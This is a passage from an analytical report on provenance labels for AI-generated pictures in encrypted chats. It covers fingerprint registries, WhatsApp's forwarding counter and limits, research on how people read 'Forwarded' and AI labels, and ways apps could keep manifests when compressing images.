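False matches become more common as a registry grows. If a registry holds N pictures and each comparison has a probability p of a false match, searching for an unregistered picture will produce N × p false matches on average. If p is one in ten million, a registry of 100,000 pictures produces one false match per 100 searches, and a registry of ten million produces one per search. To limit the larger registry to one per 100 searches, p would have to be one in a billion, which is too low for Kazempourradi and colleagues to have measured with their data.

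Gowal and colleagues suggest storing fingerprints of generated pictures for a limited time, which would keep costs and false matches down. That would work badly for private chats, where a picture may resurface years after its fingerprint has expired.

Near-copies, such as pictures of the same artwork on different phone cases, caused most of the false matches in the product registry. Checking the details of each match against the stored original didn't solve this, because the details matched too. Private chats are full of similar material. Thousands of good-morning cards may use the same sunrise with different words, and a registry could easily return the manifest of the wrong card.

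A more serious mistake can happen when a picture exists in both marked and unmarked versions. *ScopeBind* (2026) describes a system that matches edited pictures to registered, watermarked releases. In tests with 4,160 unmarked pictures, it wrongly accepted two as registered releases, compared with 135 for an alternative method. The two it accepted were altered copies of the unmarked originals, so the system had found the right scene but the wrong version. If someone registered an AI-edited version of a genuine news photo, a fingerprint search on the genuine photo could return the edited version's manifest, and the recipient would wrongly read that AI had altered the photo.

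A manifest and a watermark can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions* examines AI-generated pictures that have both an AI watermark and a signed manifest describing them as edited by a person. An app would label such a picture as human work if it checked only the manifest, and as AI if it checked only the watermark.

Watermarks can also interfere with fingerprints. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint, the ISCC code, so much that 62% of marked pictures no longer matched their originals. A registry that stored only the original's fingerprint could fail to match the watermarked copy that people share.

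Fingerprints also pose a privacy risk, because the manifest stores the fingerprint as the soft binding's value. For several common types of fingerprint, researchers have reconstructed a recognisable version of the picture from the fingerprint alone. If a photographer blurs a face but leaves the original's fingerprint in the manifest, a reader might recover a rough image of the unblurred scene.

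## What have forwarding labels and forwarding limits achieved?

Few messaging apps read manifests or look for watermarks, but WhatsApp has labeled forwarded messages in encrypted chats since 2018. These labels describe how a message reached a chat. They aren't provenance labels, because they don't identify the camera or AI tool behind a picture, but they too have to work without WhatsApp's server reading the messages. They are also the nearest thing to a large field trial of labels in private chats.

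### A counter inside the encrypted message

The tags depend on the forwarding score, the hidden number that researchers used to measure chains in Uttar Pradesh. According to WABetaInfo, a site that follows new versions of the app, the score doesn't show who created the message or who sent it before. Users could once see the score in a message's details, but WhatsApp removed that feature.

For the politician picture, the counter would work like this:

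1. The woman sends the picture from her gallery. Her client gives the message a score of zero, and her family sees no tag.
2. Her brother forwards it to his football group. His client raises the score to one and encrypts the new message. The group sees a "Forwarded" tag.
3. Each further forward adds one. Once the score reaches five, clients show a double arrow and the words "Forwarded many times".

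The server delivers all these messages without access to the number. The recipient's client reads it after decryption to determine which tag to show. Because the sender's client sets the number, someone with a modified app could presumably reset it to zero.

The counter also stops measuring the length of a forwarding chain once it reaches five forwards. In the data behind *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), a tool for donating chats to researchers, every message labelled "forwarded many times" has the value 127, however long its chain is. About 1% of messages in Brazil had that value, and the share in India was similar.

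A picture with a low score may still have reached many people. If one person forwards it to 100 chats, all 100 copies have a score of one. The doctoral thesis *Activism and Misinformation on WhatsApp* (Melo, 2022) gives an example in which people share the same file 19 times and only one copy gets the forwarded-many-times label. The other copies are on shorter branches, or on new chains that began when somebody uploaded the file again.

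### The same counter sets the limits

WhatsApp introduced its first forwarding limits in July 2018, after a series of lynchings in India, its largest market. It has tightened them several times since:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Test of a limit of 20 chats at a time worldwide and five in India |
| January 2019 | Limit of five chats at a time worldwide |
| 2019 | Double-arrow label for messages forwarded many times |
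| April 2020 | Messages with that label can go to only one chat at a time |
| 2022 | Any forwarded message can go to only one group at a time |

The first two rows come from WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018, updated January 2019), except for the figure of 20, which Fortune (2018) reported. In India, WhatsApp also removed the quick forward button beside pictures and videos. The company announced the one-chat limit on its blog on 7 April 2020. The 2022 rule began in test versions of the Android app, according to Haslam's *WhatsApp is limiting how people forward messages to each other*.

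The rules that Melo describes as of 2022 depend on the score:

- **Zero:** a user can forward the message to five chats at a time.
- **One to four:** the limit is still five chats, but only one of them can be a group.
- **Five or more:** the user can forward it to one chat at a time.

Later studies describe the same limits, and WhatsApp's help page *How to prevent the spread of misinformation* still gives a chain of five chats as the threshold for the double arrow.

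These limits apply to each use of the forward button, so a determined person can still send the politician picture to 30 groups by forwarding it 30 times. When the one-chat limit arrived, MacRumors (2020) noted that mass forwarding remained possible but took far more manual effort.

### Most copies of "viral" files had no viral label

In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) measured how often the label appears on widely shared material, using about 10 million messages from 1,101 public Brazilian groups that discuss politics. Melo's thesis reports the same analysis at greater length and dates the messages to five months around the 2022 presidential election.

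Forwarding was common in these groups, but much more so for some kinds of message than for others:

| Type | Sent directly | Forwarded | Forwarded many times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.0% | 16.1% | 0.9% |
| Audio | 81.8% | 14.6% | 3.6% |
| Images | 54.5% | 38.6% | 6.9% |
| Videos | 34.2% | 52.0% | 13.8% |
| Documents | 24.4% | 57.4% | 18.2% |

The percentages don't apply to family chats. In about a tenth of the groups, more than half of all messages were forwards, and some groups did little except collect material from elsewhere.

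The researchers then used hashes to find copies of the same file, including copies that WhatsApp had no way of connecting. They started with the 136,924 pictures, videos, recordings and documents that had the forwarded-many-times label on at least one copy. Those files appeared 1,037,113 times in the monitored groups, and 612,855 of the appearances lacked the label:

612,855 ÷ 1,037,113 = 59%

This is the study's central result, and it is easy to misread. The 59% is a share of appearances, and only of files that had the label somewhere in the data. A file that appeared in hundreds of groups without ever getting the label isn't in the calculation at all. Nor does the figure mean that 59% of the copies had no tag of any kind, because many may have had the ordinary "Forwarded" tag. (The thesis gives the figure as 69% in one summary, but its own counts produce 59%.)

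Melo and colleagues conclude that WhatsApp's measures are easy to get around. They are, but the 59% figure doesn't measure how often people do so. A copy can lack the label because somebody re-uploaded the file, which resets the counter to zero, or because it is fewer than five forwards from the sender, in which case the counter is working as designed.

Early copies alone could produce a figure as high as 59%. In the tree from earlier sections, each group passes a picture to four others for five rounds. Even if everyone uses the forward function, the double arrow appears only in the last round, so 341 of the 1,365 groups (25%) don't see it. If each group passes the picture to two others, 31 of the 63 groups (49%) don't see it. In a single chain of six groups, five don't.

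The files' addresses provide better evidence of re-uploading. WhatsApp gives each upload its own address on the server, and a forwarded file keeps its address. Melo found identical files with different addresses, which the thesis calls clones. These must have come from separate uploads, and files that had spread widely often had many clones. A few clones may be forwards of files that WhatsApp had since deleted from its server, but that is unlikely to explain most of them.

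The shared address also supports the earlier inference that forwarding leaves a manifest intact.

Missing labels are most worrying on the most widely shared files. Among files that appeared more than 100 times, none had the label on every copy, only 31% had it on more than half of their copies, and 14% had it on no copy. These files have had many chances to be forwarded in long chains, so one would expect the label to be common. But some may have spread because a few people posted them directly in dozens of groups, in which case the score would also be zero.

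The label appeared more consistently on recordings than on images. Most widely shared recordings had it on more than half of their copies, while many widely shared images had it on none. The data don't show why, but people may find the same image on several websites and upload it from each, whereas a voice message usually starts inside WhatsApp.

### The counter belongs to the message

WhatsApp's forwarding counter shows that a label can travel through encrypted chats on an app with more than a billion users, without revealing the message to the company or the earlier senders to the recipient. An "AI-generated" tag could work the same way. The first sender's app would check the picture and put the result in a field of the encrypted message, and later senders' apps would copy that field when they forwarded the picture.

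That tag would have the counter's main weakness. The score is part of the message, not the picture, so it is lost when someone saves the picture. Manifests and watermarks stay with the saved file, so the 59% is a poor estimate of how many provenance labels would be lost, especially since it includes early copies that were never supposed to have the forwarding label.

The difference shows up in the 1,365-group tree. Suppose re-uploads make up one hop in ten, each re-upload destroys a manifest and resets the score, and the first group receives an intact manifest:

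| Share of hops that are re-uploads | Groups that receive a manifest | Groups that see the double arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 75% |
| 10% | 61% | 44% |
| 30% | 20% | 13% |

The manifest works better than the double arrow because it is useful from the first copy. The double arrow appears only after five forwards in a row, so one re-upload late in the chain is enough to prevent it.

Melo warns that people who expect every widely shared item to have a double arrow may take an unlabelled copy for something personal. Similarly, people used to seeing AI labels could assume that an unlabelled AI picture is not AI-generated.

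### A simulation of the limits

When WhatsApp adopted the five-chat limit, outsiders had no data on its effects. Melo and colleagues tried to estimate them in 2019 with a model from epidemiology, using the public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia where they had tracked images. The model puts each user in one of three states:

- **Susceptible:** the user hasn't received the message.
- **Exposed:** the user has received it in a group but hasn't shared it.
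- **Infected:** the user has shared it.

The thesis summarises the movement between states in three equations:

dS/dt = −βIS

dE/dt = βIS − αE

dI/dt = αE

Here S, E and I are the numbers of users in each state. The first equation moves people out of the susceptible state faster when more users are sharing, at a rate set by β. Exposed users then begin to share at a rate set by α, the virality. With α at 0.1, an exposed user has a 10% chance of sharing in each step of the simulation and takes ten steps on average. (The paper's definitions of α and β in words overlap, so the equations are the clearer guide.)

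In the simulation, the message can move only through real group memberships, whereas the equations alone would let any user infect any other. When a user shares the message with a group, every member is exposed. A third parameter, φ, caps the number of groups a user can send it to. The researchers compared caps of five, 20 and 256, the last of which is the number of contacts a WhatsApp broadcast list can hold.

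With α and β both at 0.1, the message reached the whole connected network within about 60 steps under every limit. The researchers then varied α from 0.001 to 1 and measured how long the message took to reach everyone. They report that limits could slow it about ten times at any virality. In their conclusion, they put the slowdown at up to about 100 times, comparing low limits with the original 256. Ten times may be typical and 100 times the extreme, but they don't explain the difference.

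Most of the benefit was in India, where some users belonged to more than 300 groups. In the Brazilian and Indonesian data, few people belonged to more than five, so a limit of five made no difference to most of them. In the thesis, Melo also modelled a limit of one, which slowed the message substantially in all three countries because many people belonged to at least two groups. That result favours WhatsApp's later one-chat rule over its earlier five-chat rule, although the model applies the limit to every message from the start, whereas WhatsApp applies the one-chat limit only after five forwards.

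The researchers' other main finding, that limits can't stop a highly viral message, partly follows from how they built the model. In the basic version nobody loses interest, so everyone in the connected network eventually shares the message, and a limit can only change how soon they do. The researchers addressed this by making messages expire. With a limit of five, a message that lasted 100 steps still exposed more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 steps infected nearly all of them.

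Those results assume a virality of 0.1, which the researchers chose and did not measure. Most images in their data appeared only once, so the simulated message spreads far more readily than an ordinary image. The model covers only public groups and treats φ as a cap on how many groups a user can reach, although people using the app can forward a message again. One of the researchers told Poynter (2019) that the team had not expected the public groups to be so connected. A network of family chats may be much less connected.

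The simulation is good evidence that forwarding limits slow the spread of messages among people who belong to many groups. I wouldn't use it to predict how much the limits would slow the politician picture in family chats.

### WhatsApp's own figures

In April 2020, WhatsApp wrote that its earlier limits had reduced forwarded messages by 25% worldwide. Later that month, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020), the company announced that highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% since the one-chat limit took effect about two weeks earlier.

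Both figures measure forwards, not how many people saw false claims. The new limit was bound to reduce forwards somewhat, even if just as many people kept passing messages on. For example, if people had been forwarding each highly forwarded message to an average of 3.3 chats and the limit reduced that to one, forwards would drop by 70%.

The timing also makes the 70% fall hard to interpret. WhatsApp introduced the limit during the first weeks of the pandemic, after what it called a significant increase in forwarding. Some of the fall may have been a return to normal, and two weeks is too short to tell whether people later found ways around the limit.

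Re-uploads are a more serious gap, because the count leaves out the new copies. If users switched entirely from forwarding to re-uploading, the limits would appear to have worked completely. WhatsApp could examine this only in part, because its server can't tell that two encrypted uploads are the same picture. Even the count of highly forwarded messages presumably depends on users' apps reporting totals to the company, since the forwarding score is encrypted.

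The 25% fall is probably real, because WhatsApp tested the limit for six months and one would expect people to forward much less when forwarding is more tedious. But neither figure measures whether misinformation fell by more or by less than prayers, jokes and good-morning cards.

### Does a delay give checks time to arrive?

Slowing a false message helps if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a fact-checker publishing a verdict or a newspaper finding the original photograph. Melo and colleagues point to a window of around 50 steps in their simulation when many users had received the message but not yet shared it. Disabling forwarding of the message then could prevent much of the later spread.

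To convert steps into minutes, they made simulated users wait before sharing, with waiting times based on real images. All of these runs used the five-chat limit:

- In India, the message exposed 60% of users in the first 200 minutes when the waits matched the gaps between real posts.
- In Brazil, it infected about half of users in two days when the waits matched how long real images took to reach successive numbers of groups.
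- In Indonesia, it took more than two weeks to infect 80% of users.

A fact-checker might be able to respond within two weeks, or sometimes two days, but rarely within 200 minutes. A forwarding limit of five may therefore delay messages long enough for fact-checkers to respond in slower networks, but achieve little in the Indian groups, where automated posting was more common.

Melo cites 2020 research by Reis and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of misinformation shares in WhatsApp groups came after a fact-checker had debunked the item. Any delay in spread increases the share of copies that arrive after a fact-check exists, but it doesn't bring the fact-check into the chat. Members of the private groups described in an earlier section almost never posted corrections themselves.

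The thesis also models fact-checking as a vaccine. In every step, each user has a chance r of seeing a fact-check and becoming immune. When r was 0.1, equal to the virality, fact-checking sharply reduced the number of infected users, and even an r of 0.001 kept the message from infecting everybody. But the fact-check seems to be available from the first step, and it works on everyone who sees it. The experiment therefore supports distributing fact-checks widely, but it doesn't test whether a forwarding limit gives fact-checkers enough time to write them.

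WhatsApp has used the forwarding score to encourage users to check messages. WABetaInfo describes a shortcut, added in 2020, that lets users search the web for the text of a message forwarded many times. A similar shortcut for pictures would need to send the picture, or a fingerprint of it, to a search service.

Provenance labels depend much less on delay, because a generator's mark is there from the first post. Delay mainly helps with unmarked pictures and with real photographs that have false captions, which somebody has to research.

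### Do limits push people to re-upload?

Forwarding limits could also harm provenance labels. If the app makes forwarding tedious, people may re-upload pictures instead, and re-uploading in WhatsApp's photo mode would destroy any surviving manifest.

Melo suggests that people may re-upload images to escape the limits. The clones show that separate uploads are common, but not why people made them. Someone may have found the picture on a website, or saved it earlier and forgotten where it came from. Popular Science's *How to get rid of the ‘forwarded’ label on WhatsApp* explains how to avoid the tag, but its example is a funny GIF for a friend's group chat, where the sender cares about how the message looks rather than how many people it reaches.

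Nobody seems to have tested whether the limits increased re-uploading, so the claim that they strip labels is an inference. It is plausible, especially since 2022, when the one-group rule began to affect messages after a single forward. But some people who reach a limit will give up, and others can keep forwarding the message one chat at a time, which preserves both the forwarding score and the file.

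The data for a test may already exist. Melo's team has collected messages from Brazilian public groups since 2018, including the period before and after the April 2020 change. Researchers could count the separate uploads of each widely shared picture in both periods, and compare pictures that had reached a score of five with those that hadn't. If the limit caused re-uploading, uploads should have risen mainly for pictures that had reached five.

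Even if the inference is right, limits could still reduce the number of people who see an unlabelled picture, because they reduce the number who see it at all. Here are two invented cases, again using a five-round tree in which every re-upload destroys the manifest:

| | No limit | Effective limit | Weak limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that each group passes it to | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Share of hops that are re-uploads | 10% | 30% | 30% |
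| Groups reached | 1,365 | 364 | about 1,075 |
| Groups with a labelled copy | 837 (61%) | 77 (21%) | about 213 (20%) |
| Groups with an unlabelled copy | 528 | 287 | about 862 |

The effective limit makes labels rarer but still nearly halves the number of unlabelled copies. The weak limit barely slows the picture's spread and leaves more groups with an unlabelled copy than if WhatsApp had done nothing.

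## Do people notice, understand and act on labels in chats?

WhatsApp has tagged forwarded messages in its encrypted chats since 2018. Researchers have asked people what they think the tags mean, and few in the UK understand them as WhatsApp intended. AI labels have been tested mainly on mock social media posts. These labels usually make people a little more sceptical of a picture but often don't change whether they would share it.

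### What people think "Forwarded" means

Researchers at Loughborough University reported in 2023 on long interviews with 102 people in the UK who used messaging apps. WhatsApp wanted its "forwarded" tags to make people think about a message's source before passing it on. Some interviewees saw the tags as a warning because they knew why WhatsApp had introduced them. Others saw no meaning in them or associated them with inappropriate jokes. Another group thought a tagged message must be important because so many people had passed it on. For them, a double arrow on a picture of a politician could be a reason to forward it.

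The interviews couldn't show how common each reading was, so the team surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. They asked what "Forwarded" and "Forwarded many times" indicated that a message might contain. The Everyday Misinformation Project's *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* (2024) gives the results for people who use messaging apps:

- About 10% understood the tags as WhatsApp intended.
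- About half didn't recall seeing the tags, didn't know what they meant or weren't sure.
- The most common misinterpretation was that the tags marked viral entertainment, such as jokes or videos.
- About 10% thought the tags marked accurate, trustworthy, useful or relevant content.

So about as many people took the tags as a recommendation as took them as a caution. But it would be harsh to judge the public by the 10% figure, because "Forwarded many times" just describes how a message travelled, and someone who expects a popular joke will often be right. Most of the viral messages that researchers collected in India, Indonesia and Colombia weren't misinformation.

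Older people and people with less formal education were least familiar with the tags. Younger people were more likely to misinterpret them, as were people who took part in large groups of friends or workmates and people who trusted most of what they saw in private chats. The most frequent users were less likely to think the tags meant a message was trustworthy, but they still tended to associate them with jokes and popular content.

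The Loughborough researchers propose five principles for warnings in encrypted apps:

1. Say clearly that a message may be misinformation, instead of only describing how it arrived.
2. Add friction, so that people have to stop and think.
3. Publicise what the warning means.
4. Take account of the relationships and social norms in private chats.
5. Combine technical features with efforts to help people tackle misinformation together.

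The first two are hard to apply to AI labels. An app can detect from a generator's mark that AI made a picture, but not whether the picture is misleading. In the Uttar Pradesh chats, about two-thirds of AI images were greetings, devotional pictures and similar material, so a misinformation warning screen before every AI image would mostly interrupt people viewing those.

### People miss labels

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 UK adults a real news article about protests in California. Everyone read the same text, but the picture was either a news agency's photograph or a close copy made with OpenAI's DALL·E. Half the participants in each group also saw a line under the picture, which either credited the photographer or stated that the image was AI-generated. The researchers later asked whether AI had made the picture:

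| Picture | Participants who said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, with credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |

Only the AI label raised the share significantly. Participants had to answer yes or no, so figures this close to half may reflect guessing more than firm suspicion. Naming the photographer and agency changed the answers by only about four percentage points, even though people spent an average of over 90 seconds on the page, much longer than the few seconds the brother may spend looking at a picture in the family chat.

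In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) placed their labels in a small banner below the image. Each participant saw only one post, yet some said afterwards that they had missed the label at first. The researchers expect people to miss more labels in a busy feed.

### Understanding where a picture came from

People who notice an AI label generally understand its literal meaning. In two experiments on political images, *It Works When It Works* found that AI labels made people think humans were less involved in making the image. This happened whether or not AI had made it, so people also believed incorrect labels. Wittenberg and colleagues found that participants rated "AI-Generated" well above "Misleading" for helping them understand how the content was made.

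More detailed labels may help. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) compared three levels of detail and found that more detailed labels were clearer and more trusted. But knowing how a picture was made isn't enough to judge whether its caption is true, and many people treat the label as if it were.

### Do labels change what people believe?

Four experiments, reported in three papers, give the best estimates for pictures. *Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) used mock Instagram posts, and *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) used simulated social media posts based on items from fact-checking sites. Effects in standard deviations (SD) show the size of a change relative to the normal spread of people's answers. A fall of 0.27 SD would move a person from the middle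 of the unlabelled group to about its 39th percentile.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | What they judged | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first | 3,223 Americans, 2023 | "AI-Generated" | Claim in a misleading post with an AI image | −0.14 SD |
| Same | Same | "Manipulated" | Same | −0.27 SD |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, second | 4,356 Americans, 2023 | AI-generated and could mislead people | Same | −0.34 SD |
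| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 German Instagram users, 2025 | "AI-generated" | Whether the event in an AI image happened | −0.27 SD |
| Same | Same | "Misleading" | Same | −0.28 SD |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 people in the US and EU, 2025 | "AI-Generated" | Whether a false claim with an AI image was true | 84.9% correct with label, 82.1% without |

These effects are modest. In the last experiment, most people rejected the false claims without help, and the label changed the answer for about three people in 100.

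The two German labels had almost the same effect, probably because the small print under "Misleading" also said that AI had generated the media. Wittenberg and colleagues separated the two kinds of information more clearly and found that each reduced belief. Combining them reduced belief the most, but by less than the sum of the separate effects.

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading AI images, so any increase in doubt counted as an improvement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues gave each participant 24 posts, six for each combination of AI or human-made image and true or false claim. This design shows whether labels help people judge claims or merely make them doubt anything with a label. Compared with people who saw no labels, those who saw them responded like this:

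| Image | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated, mostly labelled | Believed less | Believed less |
| Human-made, mostly unlabelled | No clear change | Believed more |

Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, with "AI-generated" meaning false and no label meaning true. The researchers measured how well people separated true claims from false ones with a score from signal detection theory:

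d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given participants' general tendency to disbelieve posts, those scores mean they believed roughly 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. Participants were therefore slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels, though the difference was tiny and only just statistically significant.

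The researchers couldn't find enough real examples of true claims with AI images, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false posts. Real photographs with false captions are more worrying for private chats, because they are a large part of Indian misinformation and AI labels seem to make people slightly more willing to believe the captions.

### Why the results conflict

*It Works When It Works* found that AI labels did not affect whether people thought political images were true. But *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 respondents, found that labels reduced belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. Some of the difference may be because the first study was about images and the second was about posts with claims attached. People can accept that an image is synthetic and still think it illustrates something real.

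Results for text vary more. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that people believed labelled headlines less, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. They attribute this to people assuming that AI had done all the work. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar drop for an article shown to a representative sample of UK adults, but limited effects beyond that.

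However, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested policy arguments on 1,601 Americans and found that the label made no difference to how persuasive they were. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, even though most participants believed the labels, according to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026). An argument for paying student athletes is just as good if AI wrote it, but a picture of a politician taking cash is no longer evidence that it happened if AI made the picture. The picture experiments are therefore a better guide to labels on AI-generated media than the experiments on arguments.

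The Debrief, however, describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. Some readers may think of AI as a knowledgeable source on science, so the result may not apply to a fake photograph.

### Do people still share labelled pictures?

People may still share a picture after a label makes them believe it less. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the plain "AI-Generated" label lowered people's stated willingness to share a post by 0.04 SD in the first experiment and 0.07 SD in the second, but neither change was statistically significant. The labels "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False" did reduce willingness to share in the first experiment. *It Works When It Works* also found no effect of AI labels on engagement, but *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*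 found that labels made people less willing to share posts, including true ones.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The results of Wittenberg and colleagues are compatible with a drop in sharing of up to about 0.15 standard deviations, and an experiment with 11,044 people can detect effects that smaller experiments miss. A plain AI label probably reduces willingness to share only a little, if at all.

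These experiments asked people what they would do, but Adena and colleagues measured whether readers actually signed up for the news outlet's newsletter. The sign-up rate was 36.5% with the uncredited photograph and between 37.0% and 39.3% in the other groups, so neither AI images nor labels made much difference. People who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was a real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that this belief reduces sign-ups, but they didn't randomly assign it. People who already distrust the news may be both quicker to suspect AI and less interested in a newsletter.

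Signing up for a newsletter is also very different from forwarding a picture to relatives. People forward jokes and greetings without caring whether they are true, so an AI label on a birthday card gives them little reason not to forward it.

### Unlabelled pictures can gain credibility

If some AI pictures have labels, people may assume that unlabelled ones are real, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by labelling three of the six AI images in a set of 12. People who had seen a label rated unlabelled images 0.057 SD more authentic than people who hadn't did, about a fifth the size of the direct effect.

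The increase in trust isn't all bad, because it was clearest for genuine photographs, where more trust is justified. It was smaller and not statistically significant for unlabelled AI images. Similarly, *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect for unlabelled AI images. It attributes this to labels making the unlabelled images seem more authentic while also making people more suspicious in general.

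The balance between these effects depends on how many misleading pictures get a label. If a share s of them do, the German figures imply an average change in perceived authenticity of

change = −0.27 × s + 0.057 × (1 − s)

This is zero when s is about 17%. Below that, the extra trust in unlabelled items outweighs the doubt about labelled ones.

| Share of misleading items with an AI label | Average change |
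|---|---|
| 8% (BOOM's 2025 fact-checks, if 38% of AI items are marked) | +0.03 SD |
| 20.5% (the same fact-checks, if every AI item is marked) | −0.01 SD |

Both changes are too small to worry about on their own. The calculation probably exaggerates the harm, because it applies the average effect for all unlabelled images to misleading ones and assumes people would react to labels in a chat as they did when a quarter of the posts had one. But it shows why incomplete labelling may bring little overall benefit, even if each label works as well as it did in Germany.

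When Höltervennhoff and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a third of the images for some participants, those participants still relied on the labels. Even among participants whose labels were all correct, 67% reported noticing AI images without labels and 49% reported real images wrongly labelled as AI, though the questions may have prompted those answers. About 76% of the people who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms.

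### Content Credentials on genuine photographs

Labels that vouch for genuine photographs have a different aim, to make people trust a picture more. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, tested them with 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway. Each person saw six news previews with one of four levels of information:

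- no Content Credentials
- a small "Content Credentials" badge
- the badge with the source, date, place and a note about edits
- a full panel with an image description, verification details and an account of the edits.

People who saw provenance information rated the images as more transparent and credible, and trusted the news outlet more. The outlets included trusted ones, such as the BBC, and distrusted ones, such as The Sun.

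All the pictures were genuine, so the experiment couldn't test whether the labels help people recognise fakes. The researchers also used placeholder text for the editing history and filled in some details they couldn't find. People therefore gave more trust to panels that were partly invented. This is encouraging for publishers, but it suggests that forged manifests could gain trust too. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that people may mistake a credible record for proof that the content is true.

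An earlier experiment more closely resembles what happens to manifests in chats. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) asked 595 people in the US and UK to rate pictures and videos in a mock Twitter feed, then showed them the same feed with provenance information. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people trusted media less when its provenance was incomplete, and even less when the app marked the provenance as invalid. Sometimes this made their judgement of the content less accurate.

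People rated every item twice, so they could easily have guessed that the researchers wanted to see a change. Even so, the result supports the earlier argument against copying an old manifest into a compressed picture.

### What carries over to a family chat?

No published experiment seems to have tested AI labels or Content Credentials in a messaging app or a realistic copy of one. The experiments above used mock social media posts, news articles and plain text. The Loughborough survey covered real labels in real chats, but it measured what people remembered and understood, not what they did with a tagged message.

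The biggest difference between these experiments and a family chat is that people in the chat know who sent the picture. Pawelczyk et al. and Höltervennhoff et al. blurred the account names so that people's opinions of the poster wouldn't affect their answers. That makes sense in an experiment on labels, but in a family chat, a man may trust the sister who sent him a picture more than a line of small text.

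There is only indirect evidence on how much this matters. Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* describes BBC tests in which provenance information increased trust among people who didn't use the BBC but had little effect on BBC users, who already trusted it. Similarly, a "captured with a camera" label might add little when people already trust the relative who sent the image. An AI label would have to overcome that trust, which is harder, and nobody seems to have measured whether it can.

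The sender also affects what people do after they notice a label. *Why people don't call out COVID-19 vaccine falsehoods on WhatsApp* (2022) describes Loughborough research on the social norms that discourage people from challenging false claims in private chats. Staying silent can make a false claim seem more legitimate. If a woman shares an AI-generated picture in a family chat, a label might help because the doubt would come from the app, and her brother wouldn't have to accuse her of anything. It might also embarrass her in front of the family and make her less willing to share labeled pictures. Wittenberg and colleagues note that they didn't measure how labels affect people's opinion of the poster, which could matter more in a family than their opinion of the post.

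Most of the experiments also put labels in plain view. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants in advance what the label meant and asked them to look for false claims. In Google Messages, the information is several taps away. If the label reduced belief in a false claim from 17.9% to 15.1%, as it did in their experiment, but only one recipient in ten opened the menu, belief would fall only to about 17.6%. The actual drop would probably be smaller, since the people who check are likely to be those who already doubt the picture.

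Labels may also have less effect as people get used to them. Each participant in the experiments saw at most a few dozen posts, while someone in a busy family group might see "AI-generated" on greeting cards every morning. The label might then seem as ordinary as "Forwarded" when it appears on an AI-generated picture of a politician.

The participants also don't represent many family groups well. Only four of the 877 people in the German experiment were 65 or older, as were 45 of the 1,354 in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Older people were also among those least familiar with WhatsApp's forwarding tags. The participants lived in the US and Europe, while most of the evidence on how pictures spread through chats comes from India and Brazil.

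For a better test, researchers could recruit pairs of relatives or friends and give them a copy of a messaging app. One person would send the other a mix of real and AI-made pictures, with the label under the picture, behind a menu or missing. The researchers could then count how many people opened the menu, replied to the sender or forwarded the picture, and compare those counts with the results when a stranger sent the same pictures.

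## What could messaging apps change without reading messages?

WhatsApp's photo mode destroys provenance manifests on the sender's phone, before encryption, so the app could preserve them there without WhatsApp seeing the picture. Other changes would disclose more about users. Looking up a picture online can reveal who has doubts about it, and tracing a picture can reveal who sent it.

### Keeping a record when the app shrinks a picture

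Suppose the woman's copy of the politician picture still has its manifest. Her client could save the useful part before it shrinks the picture:

1. It validates the manifest, using a list of trusted signers stored on the phone.
2. It shrinks and compresses the picture as usual.
3. It copies a few facts into a short record, such as the generator's name and the fact that AI made the picture.
4. It encrypts the record and sends it with the picture's keys.

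The only change visible to the server would be a slightly longer encrypted message. But everyone who received the picture could read the provenance record, so the client would have to leave out anything sensitive.

For an AI picture, the generator's name is enough. The app should drop the location, exact time, device details, thumbnail and photographer's name from a camera's manifest unless the sender chooses to keep them. Some of this information is unreliable anyway. Golaszewski and colleagues, for example, were able to change Pixel 10 Pro coordinates. But a record could expose the false caption on the dog attack video only if it included a place. An app could offer to include just the country and month, which would reveal far less than coordinates and an exact time.

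Someone also has to sign the record. The generator's signature covers the original bytes, so the brother's client can't use it to validate the smaller picture. An unsigned record, like the forwarding score, is only as reliable as the sender's app, because someone with a modified client could attach "captured with a camera" to an AI picture.

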